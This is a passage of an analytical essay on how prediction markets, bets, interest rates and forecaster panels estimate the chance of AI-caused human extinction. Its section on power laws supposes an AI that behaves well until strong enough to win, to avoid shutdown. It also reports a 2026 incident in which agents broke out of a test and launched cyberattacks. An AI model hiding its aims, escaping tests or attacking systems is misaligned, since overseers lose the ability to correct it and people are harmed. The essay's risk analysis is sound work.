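Loans have the opposite effect and lower the price of YES. Manifold lends users some mana free of interest against the positions they hold, so they can keep a NO share and still have mana for other trades. If these loans covered the whole cost of the share, r would in effect be zero and so would the line. NO would then be worth buying at any price below 100, and traders would drive YES to zero whatever they believed about the chance of extinction. Removing the interest problem therefore wouldn't make the price accurate.

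Read as probabilities, the prices for the two deadlines imply a risk of extinction of about 1.5% a year until 2030 and only about 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. Someone could believe this, perhaps because they expect the first years of very capable AI to determine whether humanity survives. But the prices don't show that anyone does, since traders have no financial reason to make them consistent with each other.

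A separate Manifold market on human extinction from any cause provides a more direct check. Under its published criteria, it resolves as NO if at least one human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. The criteria define humans as biological creatures who are descended from people alive around 2000 or able to have children with them. AI systems and uploaded minds don't count.

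Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. Yet the market's creator remarked that it was trading below the AI-only market, and was not surprised. The creator blamed the incentives, along with the conjunction fallacy, which is the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than the broader event that includes it. (Some traders may also have read "wipe out humanity" more loosely than the death of the last human, which would excuse part of the difference.)

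In an ordinary market, traders would soon remove such a contradiction. Suppose a YES share on extinction from any cause costs 3 cents and a YES share on extinction from AI costs 5. A trader could buy YES on any cause for 3 cents and NO on AI for 95. The first share pays 100 cents if AI kills everyone, and the second pays 100 if humanity survives, so the trader would spend 98 cents for a guaranteed 100. But the YES share pays only when the trader is dead, so the 3 cents are wasted. The NO share alone offers a poor return, and the contradiction can last.

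The any-cause market has one exception to the payoff problem. Its creator noted that if all humans were uploaded to computers, the question would resolve as YES and the winners could collect, provided Manifold still existed. A self-interested trader who holds a YES share until the market resolves is therefore betting on uploading, a form of extinction that people might choose.

### Markets with real money

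Neither Polymarket nor its competitor Kalshi appears to list a market on human extinction, although their users do bet on other disasters. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counts 2,821 markets on the two sites that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trading volume. Some of these markets have obvious practical users, such as the energy traders and shipping companies exposed to the 2026 Iran war. A shipping company can insure itself against a war by betting that it will happen, but no company can insure itself against extinction this way.

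The law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act allows the federal regulator of such contracts to ban those involving war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The Act doesn't mention extinction, but it lets the regulator add similar activities to that list.

The sites can also remove markets. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket removed a market on nuclear detonations within hours, after it had drawn close to a million dollars in trades. Deaths can make a market hard to settle. 404 Media's *With Iran War, Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has* reports that Kalshi users had spent $54 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader, and that the result was still ambiguous after his assassination.

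Using real money would not solve the payoff problem, because the derivation does not depend on the currency. People who want to bet dollars on the end of the world have had to do so privately, with the optimist paying first, as Caplan (2026) describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

### What holds the price up

If a YES share is worth nothing at the deadline, the obvious reason to own one is to resell it earlier. A trader who buys at 5 cents and sells at 10 after alarming news doubles their mana. To make this trade, they need an opinion about what other traders will pay, but not about extinction.

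Some users bet on the price of an extinction market. In one market listed on Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, they bet on whether Yudkowsky's AI doom market will be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than the 21% it showed on 27 September 2023. These bets can pay out normally because they depend on a price published on a website.

Resale can't support a price forever among purely self-interested traders. The last buyer before the deadline will be left with a worthless share, so they shouldn't pay anything for it. The buyer before them should foresee this and not pay either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer. Traders who sell early can also lose their profit, because Manifold takes it back and returns everyone's stakes if moderators cancel a market.

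The price therefore stays above zero only if some people don't mind losing mana. Many of them probably want to register an opinion. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, calls many of the markets "mana-weighted polls". A user who spends 10,000 mana on YES moves the price far more than one who spends 10, and people who think the price is too high may not take part at all, so the price is neither the median opinion nor the mean.

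Other extinction markets are for fun. One on Kendiukhov's list is about whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the applicable markets correctly. Another, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, had nine traders. Under its rules, the correct answer is the organisation most responsible for the extinction, yet the prices of the listed answers added up to 365%.

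### The reputation defence

Manifold says its traders compete for "social prestige" and a sense of progress. The defence is that mana was never worth any money, so people who trade it must care about being right and being seen to be right. They might then correct a bad extinction price even when they wouldn't profit from doing so.

Prestige works as an incentive for ordinary questions. Play-money markets have a record of useful forecasts, and Manifold publishes its own calibration data. But prestige fails for extinction for the same reason money does. Nobody would be left to admire a trader who correctly predicted it, and anyone who looks back at the record will see that the NO side was right.

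Manifold can also withdraw the official rewards. Markets count towards users' league rankings by default, but Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* lets moderators make a market "unranked" if nobody could ever resolve it. Its example is "Will all humans die by AI". Unranked markets don't count towards leagues and aren't eligible for loans. A market that nobody could resolve may also lose the mana that the site adds to make trading easier.

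The creator of the Manifold market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to* declared it unranked from the start to avoid disrupting the leagues. A commenter complained that bad answers had no consequences.

The calibration record can't show that traders care enough about accuracy to correct prices at a loss, because the only extinction markets it can ever include are those that resolved as NO. Comparing the AI-only market with the any-cause market is a better test of this defence, since nobody has to wait for the deadline. When the creator compared the two, the AI-only price was higher than the any-cause price, an error that traders should have corrected if the defence were right. This is only one comparison, so it is weak evidence against the defence.

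### Metaculus and its forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Its users state probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast, and they earn points for accuracy. They don't tie up money, so the interest rate has no effect and a sceptic can say 0.01% without giving up a better investment.

Forecasters who care only about their score still do best by assigning extinction a probability of zero. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this is part of a wider problem, since a proper scoring rule generally stops being proper once forecasters care more about their score under one outcome than under another.

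Hoga and Lehmann consider an event that could happen at any time, such as a war. Forecasters who are scored as soon as it happens have a reason to exaggerate the chance that it happens early, because they would receive that score sooner. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that people respond to this incentive in data from a Metaculus forecasting tournament.

Extinction shifts the weights the other way, because forecasters have less reason to care about a score they won't be alive to receive. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p, and weights the score by w if the event happens and by 1 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by stating wp/(wp + 1 − p). For a belief of 10%, a weight of one half gives about 5%, and a weight of zero gives zero. Hoga and Lehmann didn't test extinction questions, but their result makes it harder to assume that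 Metaculus users ignore such incentives.

The pressure to shade forecasts towards zero is probably weak for questions about 2100. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is due to resolve in July 2100. Few of today's forecasters will live to see their score, so they gain almost nothing by shading an answer towards zero and little by answering honestly, which makes the forecast more like a survey answer.

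In October 2025 the community forecast on that question was 2%, from 76 forecasters. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers extinction from any cause, stood at 1% in November 2025, from about 1,700 forecasters. Rounding aside, both forecasts can be right only if someone is still alive in 2100 in about half of the scenarios where AI cuts humanity below 5,000. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the two questions attracted different people.

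Another question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), has a shorter horizon that starts when artificial general intelligence arrives. By October 2025, 142 forecasters had answered it, and they also put the probability at 2%.

Metaculus users give much higher figures for catastrophe at the 10% threshold. In November 2025, they put the chance of one before 2100, from any cause, at 35%. In June 2026, they gave a 25% chance that AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). Multiplying the two gives nearly 9% for an AI catastrophe this century. Another question in the series asks whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. The forecast in December 2024 was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. Including that forecast lowers the product to about 4%.

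Killing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million people. On another Metaculus question, forecasters give a 22% chance that extinction follows within 20 years of the population falling that low, which brings the combined probability to about 0.9%. This is close to the 1% that forecasters give when asked directly about extinction, although the forecasts come from different dates and groups.

The forecasts haven't always agreed so well. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares an earlier forecast of a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 with an implied 12% chance of a population decline of more than 95%. Both could be right only if at most about one in forty such collapses led to extinction by 2100.

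Forecasters also disagree more than a single community figure shows. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had a median forecast of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% from 44 people. If the mean weighted everyone equally, the higher half of the forecasts must have averaged at least 37%.

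## Can a bet on extinction be made to pay?

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect winnings afterwards, so the bet has to pay them in advance. *Betting on bad futures* summarises a 2012 proposal by the economist Garett Jones. Alice thinks the world will end within a year and Bob doesn't, so Bob gives Alice money today. She has up to a year to enjoy it if she is right. If the world survives the year, she pays him back with something extra.

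### Payment in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so a few thousand survivors would be enough for Caplan to win. Caplan also wins if somebody uses an AI under their control to end the world in the way they intended. The bet therefore covers only something close to literal extinction caused by loss of control of an AI.

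It is tempting to work out a probability from these terms. Suppose Yudkowsky spends the $100 straight away and treats a dollar in 2030 as worth 1/(1 + r)^13 of a dollar today, where r is the yearly real interest rate (the rate after inflation). If p is the chance that AI ends the world in time, the bet breaks even when

100 = 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^13, or p = 1 − (1 + r)^13/2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
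|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5.5% | About zero |

The bet favors Yudkowsky if the true probability is above the break-even figure and Caplan if it is below. Someone who assumed a 2% rate might conclude that Yudkowsky gave extinction by 2030 at least a 35% chance.

This doesn't follow, as the economist Scott Sumner suggested in a comment under the post. He asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 2%, he would owe about $129 in 2030, and only if the world survived. That is better than owing Caplan $200, and Caplan's offer would be the better deal only if banks charged more than 5.5%. The probability of extinction cancels out of this comparison, as it does for a trader buying NO on Manifold. It affects the decision only for someone who can't borrow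 and has no savings to spend instead.

Caplan, as the lender, described the bet as mainly a bet on real interest rates staying below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect if it ended.

The risk of default makes the bet harder to interpret, because the lender loses the repayment whether the borrower defaults or the world ends. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay, his expected repayment would be $160 even with no risk of extinction, and his return would drop from 5.5% to about 3.7% a year. At a 2% interest rate, his break-even probability of extinction would drop from 35% to 19%. The two risks may also be linked. Another commenter expected Caplan to revise his view of Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the dangers of AI became clearer.

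Requiring the borrower to lock up $200 at the start would protect the lender, but it would leave the borrower with no extra money to spend before extinction, which was the borrower's only reason to take the bet.

Yudkowsky's explanation makes it even harder to infer his beliefs from the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival in order to exploit Caplan's luck. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", and the terms required Caplan to mention this motive when announcing it. Only $100 was at stake, so both men probably valued the publicity more than the money.

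Few people have made similar bets. In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns against AI development, took $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same deadline. Doubling the money in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19% a year, which is much worse for the borrower than Yudkowsky's terms.

Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. A sceptic gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay back twice that amount, adjusted for inflation, if he or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. He put the chance of never having to pay at about half. However, he said that his main motive was to signal how serious he was, that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. Someone who expected such returns could profit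 from the bet without believing in doom.

Caplan thinks doomers would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, but he says he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. If enough people borrowed this way, interest rates would rise.

### Interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make this the basis of a test. People save so that they will have money later. Those who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do those who expect to be much richer soon. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. The simplest version is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

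r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer having things now, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a yearly hazard of h changes the rule to r = ρ + h + g/σ. If every saver shared Hubinger's view and acted on it, the extra risk of about 1% a year would raise real interest rates by about one percentage point. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million would have no visible effect on rates.

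An extra point of expected growth would also raise the rate by one point if σ is 1, so one can't tell from the rate alone whether savers expect to die or to get richer. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) prove that extinction and an end to all scarcity have exactly the same effect on every asset price in their model, because money becomes useless in both.

More moderate growth might show up in share prices. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest-rate argument, notes in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that extinction risk should lower share prices, while faster growth might raise them. But faster growth might not raise them, since higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today. Surveys of investors' expectations would be more direct evidence.

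In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen a lot. According to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty on 23 November 2026. The ten-year rate had risen by about one percentage point in a year, which is also the amount that Hubinger's estimate would add.

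The rise has more ordinary explanations than fear of AI, although some of it coincided with Hubinger's warning. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that auctions of one ten-year bond produced real yields of 2.438% in July, 2.653% in September and 2.903% in November. Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* attributes the rise to persistent inflation, large government deficits, political turmoil and about $1 trillion of spending on data centres this year, which makes capital scarcer. AI can therefore raise interest rates even if nobody fears it. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* mentions the estimate of more than 10% but says that borrowing, oil prices and inflation are more immediate worries for bond investors.

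Halperin argues that current interest rates rule out a confident expectation of 30% growth any time soon, though it would be hard to tell from them whether savers expect 5% growth or today's 2 or 3%. The same limit applies to extinction. If savers expected to be dead in five years, rates would probably be well above 3%. But a 10% risk over ten years would add only one percentage point, and nobody knows to within one point what the rate would be without AI.

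Economists have also challenged the theory. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that AI could create much better products, which would make a dollar more useful in the future and give people a reason to save more. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but note that it applies only to abundance, since the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. They also accept that greater uncertainty about future income can lower rates, because people save as a precaution.

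*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. This competition raises interest rates substantially, without any fear of extinction. In a later model by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

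Markets may also get the rate wrong. Investors who think that bond yields are too low can bet on a rise, but they profit only if other people come to agree with them before extinction. They could spend more instead, but the effect on world interest rates would be negligible unless tens of millions of people also changed how much they save. The rate therefore depends mostly on the habits of ordinary savers, few of whom have considered their chance of dying in an AI disaster.

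The best evidence on how bonds respond to AI goes against the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US government bond yields fell around those dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases where Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

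Under a simple model, the average release either lowered investors' growth expectations or cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning doom or unlimited abundance, by about 0.098 percentage points. If it cut that estimate, the total over 30 releases is 2.9 points. Unless something raised the estimate between releases, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 26% per decade. It seems very unlikely that bond investors believed this in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the size of the effect surprising and consider other causes, such as AI enriching households that save a lot, or improving the government's finances and making its debt safer.

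### Smaller disasters and the power law

Another approach is to bet on something that people would survive. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one such bet. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times or at most half its 2024 size. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky should accept if the chance of either extreme is above one in six. Nobody pays until the end, so neither side is in effect lending the other money.

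The bet has the same ambiguity as interest rates, because the same side wins in either disaster or abundance. The stakes are also void if either man dies before the bet is settled, so the disasters most likely to halve the economy are also among the most likely to cancel the payment.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, wants people who fear AI to trade on the trouble they expect before the catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped more than double the security company CrowdStrike's share price in six months. One could also bet against companies vulnerable to hackers. These trades can make money, but forecasting extinction also requires an account of how hacking would lead to everyone's death.

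One candidate for the curve relating death tolls to probability is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by the same factor, as roughly happens with plagues and wars. The formula is P(at least x deaths) = C × x^(−α), where C sets the overall level and α sets how quickly the probability falls. Two markets on different death tolls are enough to work out C and α. One Manifold user has created a series of markets on AI disasters of different sizes to trace such a curve.

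Suppose a market gives a 10% chance to AI killing at least a million people, and a second market prices the chance of at least ten million deaths. Extending the curve to eight billion gives these results:

| Chance of 10 million deaths | Implied chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 2% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 0.3% |

A three-cent difference in the second market changes the answer more than 200-fold. Traders in a small market could easily make an error of that size.

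The curve may also have the wrong shape. It probably overstates the risk of extinction from plagues and wars, because some people in remote places would survive. For AI, it could understate the risk. An AI that wanted to get rid of humanity would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, since people would shut it down after a failed attempt. There would then be no smaller disasters to extrapolate from before the one that killed everybody.

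Market prices can't reveal that possibility. Imagine two worlds:

- In the first, AI has no chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of killing more than a million people with most of humanity surviving.
- In the second, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone without warning and a 9% chance of a survivable disaster on the same scale.

Traders can collect on a bet only if they survive. In the second world they survive in 90 of 100 cases, and the disaster happens in 9 of those 90, so a YES share is worth 10 cents, the same as in the first world, ignoring interest.

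However, an AI might act before it could win, either because it misjudged its strength or because it expected its developer to replace it. GlobalCapital describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and launched cyberattacks that weren't part of their task. AI systems evidently don't always stay quiet until they can win. But those agents weren't trying to wipe anyone out, so the incident is weak evidence of how a system with that aim would behave.

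### Conditional markets

A conditional market estimates how likely one event is if another happens, and bettors normally get their stakes back if the condition isn't met. One example is Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, which uses the near-extinction threshold of 5,000 people. It showed a probability of 45% if people shut down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power, and 13% if they didn't.

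Taken as advice, these prices suggest that shutting down a power-seeking AI more than triples the danger. But people can shut one down for that reason only if such an AI exists, and a world where it exists is more dangerous to begin with. Invented numbers show how far this can mislead:

| | AI is dangerous (40% chance) | AI is mostly safe (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shutdown | 80% | 10% |
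| Risk of near-extinction after a shutdown | 50% | 1% |
| Risk without a shutdown | 70% | 2% |

A shutdown lowers the risk in both columns. Yet the overall risk is 42% if there is a shutdown and 11% if there isn't, because most shutdowns happen where AI is dangerous. Perfectly informed traders would therefore produce prices much like Manifold's even though shutdowns lower the risk.

The correlation is still useful for forecasting. The questions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for the events AI experts would find most informative about catastrophic risk. If the prices were accurate, news of a shutdown would be a good reason to worry more, but not a reason to leave the AI running.

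These particular prices aren't accurate. The market had very little trading, and its prices contradict each other. The overall chance of near-extinction must lie between the two figures in each pair, so the shutdown pair puts it between 13% and 45%. Another pair gives 13% if deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, which puts the overall chance between 5% and 13%. Rounding aside, both pairs can be right only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, which would require a shutdown to be impossible and the revenue growth to be certain.

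Conditional markets don't solve the payoff problem either. Kendiukhov found that slow monopolisation of resources was the leading answer on Manifold's "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", ahead of an engineered pandemic, but no trader would be alive to profit from either answer.

A bet on extinction can work if its payment condition leaves the winner alive to collect. A commenter under Caplan's 2017 post had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. But Yudkowsky also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and the commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether anyone would. The long odds could therefore reflect doubt that anyone will build one as easily as doubt that humanity would survive it.

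## What did forecasting tournaments and panels say about 2030?

Forecasters can't be paid after extinction, so a tournament can instead reward them for something the organisers can judge beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the one-in-a-million figure for 2030. In 2026 the institute asked the experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel about an AI catastrophe, but apparently not about extinction.

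### How the 2022 tournament worked

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament where they made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and on dozens of shorter-range questions. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to existential risk. Hadshar explains that over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and written reasons in discussion with a team. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments for higher and lower figures.

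The Forecasting Research Institute gave prizes for good written reasons. It also tested bonus payments for people who both argued persuasively and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Karger and colleagues found that neither the experts nor the superforecasters persuaded the other side much in four months of discussion. Participants who commented under the institute's announcement gave some mundane reasons. One had been on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, had spent some 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another had wanted live calls to find the source of disagreements.

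The tournament's "AI experts" were also not a representative sample of people who work on AI. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are more open than most to unorthodox beliefs. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement where worry about AI is common.

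### Reciprocal scoring

For dates after 2030, XPT used reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require waiting until 2100 to calculate the scores. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the best scores.

Suppose the superforecasters' median for some risk is 0.4% and the experts' median is 3%. Ann thinks the risk is 10%, but she predicts medians of 0.5% and 3%, so her errors add up to 0.1 percentage points. Ben thinks the risk is 0.3% and predicts medians of 0.3% and 1%, so his errors add up to 2.1 points. Ann wins easily, even though her own forecast is far from both medians. Her 10% doesn't affect her score, so the scoring gives her no incentive to misstate it, or to think hard about it except where that helps her guess other people's final forecasts.

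Reciprocal scoring rests on the hope that people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the world. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argues for using such measures alongside ordinary scoring, because feedback on existential risk comes too slowly to be useful. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores make more accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether this holds over many decades.

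In the XPT, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts but 0.24% among the fifth with the best scores. For superforecasters, the corresponding medians were 0.38% and 0.088%. This looks like a reason to trust the low figures, although the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

The main objection is that reciprocal scoring may reward people for knowing what their peers think, which doesn't require skill at predicting events. Superforecasters beat the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar concedes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

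The scores could also favour low estimates among strangers. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, as one would expect if people assume that others think roughly as they do. People who already agree with the median then have an advantage in predicting it. Since the medians were close to zero and estimates can't be below zero, almost everyone far from the medians must have been above them. High estimates would therefore tend to go with poor reciprocal scores even if the estimates were correct.

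Reciprocal scoring didn't apply to the 2030 questions, so it doesn't support the one-in-a-million figure. If the institute scores the 2030 forecasts against what happens, a forecaster who cares only about the score should answer zero on the extinction question, which is the flaw described earlier. Nothing shows that the superforecasters reasoned this way. The catastrophe question has much less of this problem, because most people could survive a catastrophe and see their scores.

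### How much the definition matters

XPT's medians for AI as the cause, with extinction meaning fewer than 5,000 people alive and catastrophe more than 10% dead within five years, were:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| *Extinction as a share of catastrophe* | *1%* | *4%* | *18%* |
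| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| *Extinction as a share of catastrophe* | *6%* | *22%* | *25%* |

The shares say roughly how likely it is that an AI catastrophe, if one happens by that date, will also have brought the population below 5,000 by then. (Only roughly, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give any particular person's opinion.)

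Whether a probability refers to extinction or catastrophe matters much more for 2030 than for 2100. The experts' probability of catastrophe is 4 times their probability of extinction for 2100, but more than 17 times for 2030. For superforecasters, the ratio is about 6 for 2100 and about 100 for 2030.

Mixing the two definitions can also make the groups seem closer than they are. The superforecasters' 0.01% for a catastrophe by 2030 is half the experts' 0.02% for extinction, but on the same question the experts' estimate is 35 times as high for catastrophe and 200 times as high for extinction.

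The share might start low for at least two reasons, and the medians don't distinguish between them. First, an AI that could kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, perhaps by helping someone make a pathogen, could be much less capable than one that could kill nearly everybody. Second, forecasters might think an AI capable of killing everyone would need several years to finish, so an extinction under way in 2030 would miss the deadline.

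The superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons or natural causes to drive humans extinct by 2030, but more likely than either to do so by 2100. For 2030, they gave nuclear extinction a 0.001% chance and extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, a 0.0004% chance, four times their figure for AI. For 2100, they gave AI 0.38%, nuclear weapons 0.074% and natural causes 0.0043%. When the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share.

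The exact ratios between numbers this small deserve little weight, especially since a side experiment with members of the public found that question format can change such answers enormously.

### The reasons on each side

The argument that best explains the low extinction figures is that some people are very hard to reach. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone may number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team argued that an AI fighting humanity for control would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than people have to exterminate raccoons, since neither would be a threat.

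The strength of this argument depends on why the AI is killing people. If it kills people to remove rivals, it can stop once no survivor could shut it down. But several teams described AI killing people as a side effect of other projects. It might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers, and living in the Sahara would not protect anyone from either. These projects would be enormous, and it is hard to see how an AI could complete one by 2030, so they are better reasons to worry about extinction by 2100.

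Forecasters' near-term estimates depended largely on how soon they expected very capable AI to arrive. Those with low estimates doubted that larger versions of existing systems would be enough to produce it and pointed to a history of failed predictions about AI. Those with high estimates were impressed by what recent systems could do. GPT-3, for example, could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. They also thought that AI might improve itself very quickly once it was good enough at research.

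The argument for slow AI progress has weakened more since 2022 than the argument about remote people. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark, but remote places such as the Sahara are no easier to reach.

The teams also disagreed about what people would do. Optimists expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems, because the risk of handing over those systems would be obvious. Pessimists expected people to hand them over anyway, because AI would run them much more efficiently. One team thought that the nuclear powers' armed forces, including their submarines, would resist any AI that tried to take over factories and mines. Another replied, in effect, that a single careless developer would be enough.

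Some of the disagreement may have had little to do with AI. People who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that they see the world as more dangerous in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

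### LEAP's figures in 2026

LEAP, a monthly survey, began in June 2025, and the institute plans to continue it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *Introducing LEAP* breaks them down into 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the survey too.

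The ninth wave, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used XPT's definition of a catastrophe and included a question about one "directly caused by AI".

| Median for an AI catastrophe | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

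The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' unconditional medians. The superforecasters' medians come from a summary of a Bloomberg article on the Greek news site Insider.gr.

In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The forecast risk for 2030 is 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one, more than twelve times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030. Forecasters at both ends of the range agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

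These figures allow a rough check on what the 0.3% takes for granted. Imagine one expert who holds all three of the median views for 2030. If r is that expert's probability of rapid progress, and every other path is at least as dangerous as the slow one, then

0.3% ≥ r × 1% + (1 − r) × 0.08%,

so r can be at most about 24%. Someone who accepts the experts' conditional figures but puts the chance of rapid progress at 60% should say at least 0.63%, about twice the published median.

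LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

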